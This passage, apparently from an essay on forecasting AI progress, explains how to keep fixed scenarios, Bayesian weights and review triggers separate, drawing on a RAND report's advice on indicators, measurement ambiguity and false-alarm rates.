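These tests suggest a way to combine fixed and conditioned scenarios. The forecaster would keep four things apart:

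1. A reference set of scenarios with dates and units, which nobody edits.
2. Weights on those scenarios, which the forecaster updates by Bayes' rule on set dates.
3. A separate current forecast, re-based to the latest data and using several windows.
4. Written conditions under which the set itself comes up for review.

The fourth is necessary because weights always add up to 100%, even when every scenario fits badly. Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers set such triggers in advance and tie them to things anyone can observe. For example, they say planners should revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

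The same RAND report warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and overtaken benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single one of these events changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose beforehand, and people dispute their meaning when the time comes. The two pieces of advice fit together if a trigger obliges people to meet and reconsider, without deciding for them what to do. (Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it. Its advice on triggers is reasoned argument, not the result of a trial.)

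Both examples would need more precise wording. Completing a project of several weeks could mean succeeding half the time or four times in five, and Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons under those two standards differed tenfold. The share of AI research that AI has automated depends on how a company counts it, and only the company has the data. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may be reluctant to share such figures, and suggest an industry agreement on how to measure them.

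A numerical trigger is easier to apply. The three invented scenarios from earlier have doubling times of 4, 7 and 12 months, and the standard error of measurement is 0.7 doublings. The forecaster could promise a review whenever measured growth is more than two standard errors outside the range of the scenarios. After a year, the upper trigger would be 4.4 doublings, so the surprise of six doublings would prompt a review. But the slow scenario predicts only one doubling in a year, so even a complete stall would be within two standard errors of it, and zero measured growth would not prompt a review until about 17 months had passed. A set with a slow bottom scenario needs a second indicator to detect a stall sooner.

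Frequent checks cause false alarms. If the fastest scenario were exactly right and the monthly checks had independent errors, there would be a 24% chance of crossing the upper trigger at least once in a year. Requiring two crossings in a row would nearly eliminate these false alarms and delay a real alarm by only a month. Checking once a year would also reduce them, but Sarma and colleagues think that would be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s.

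The right trigger also depends on the decision. For security, Sarma and colleagues want governments to respond when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, before it is released. They think retraining and unemployment support can wait for visible effects on jobs, provided the government has built the programmes in advance. They want support for research and skills to continue whatever the forecasts say.

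When a review leads to a new set, the forecaster should also run the old set for at least one round to measure the effect of the change in method.
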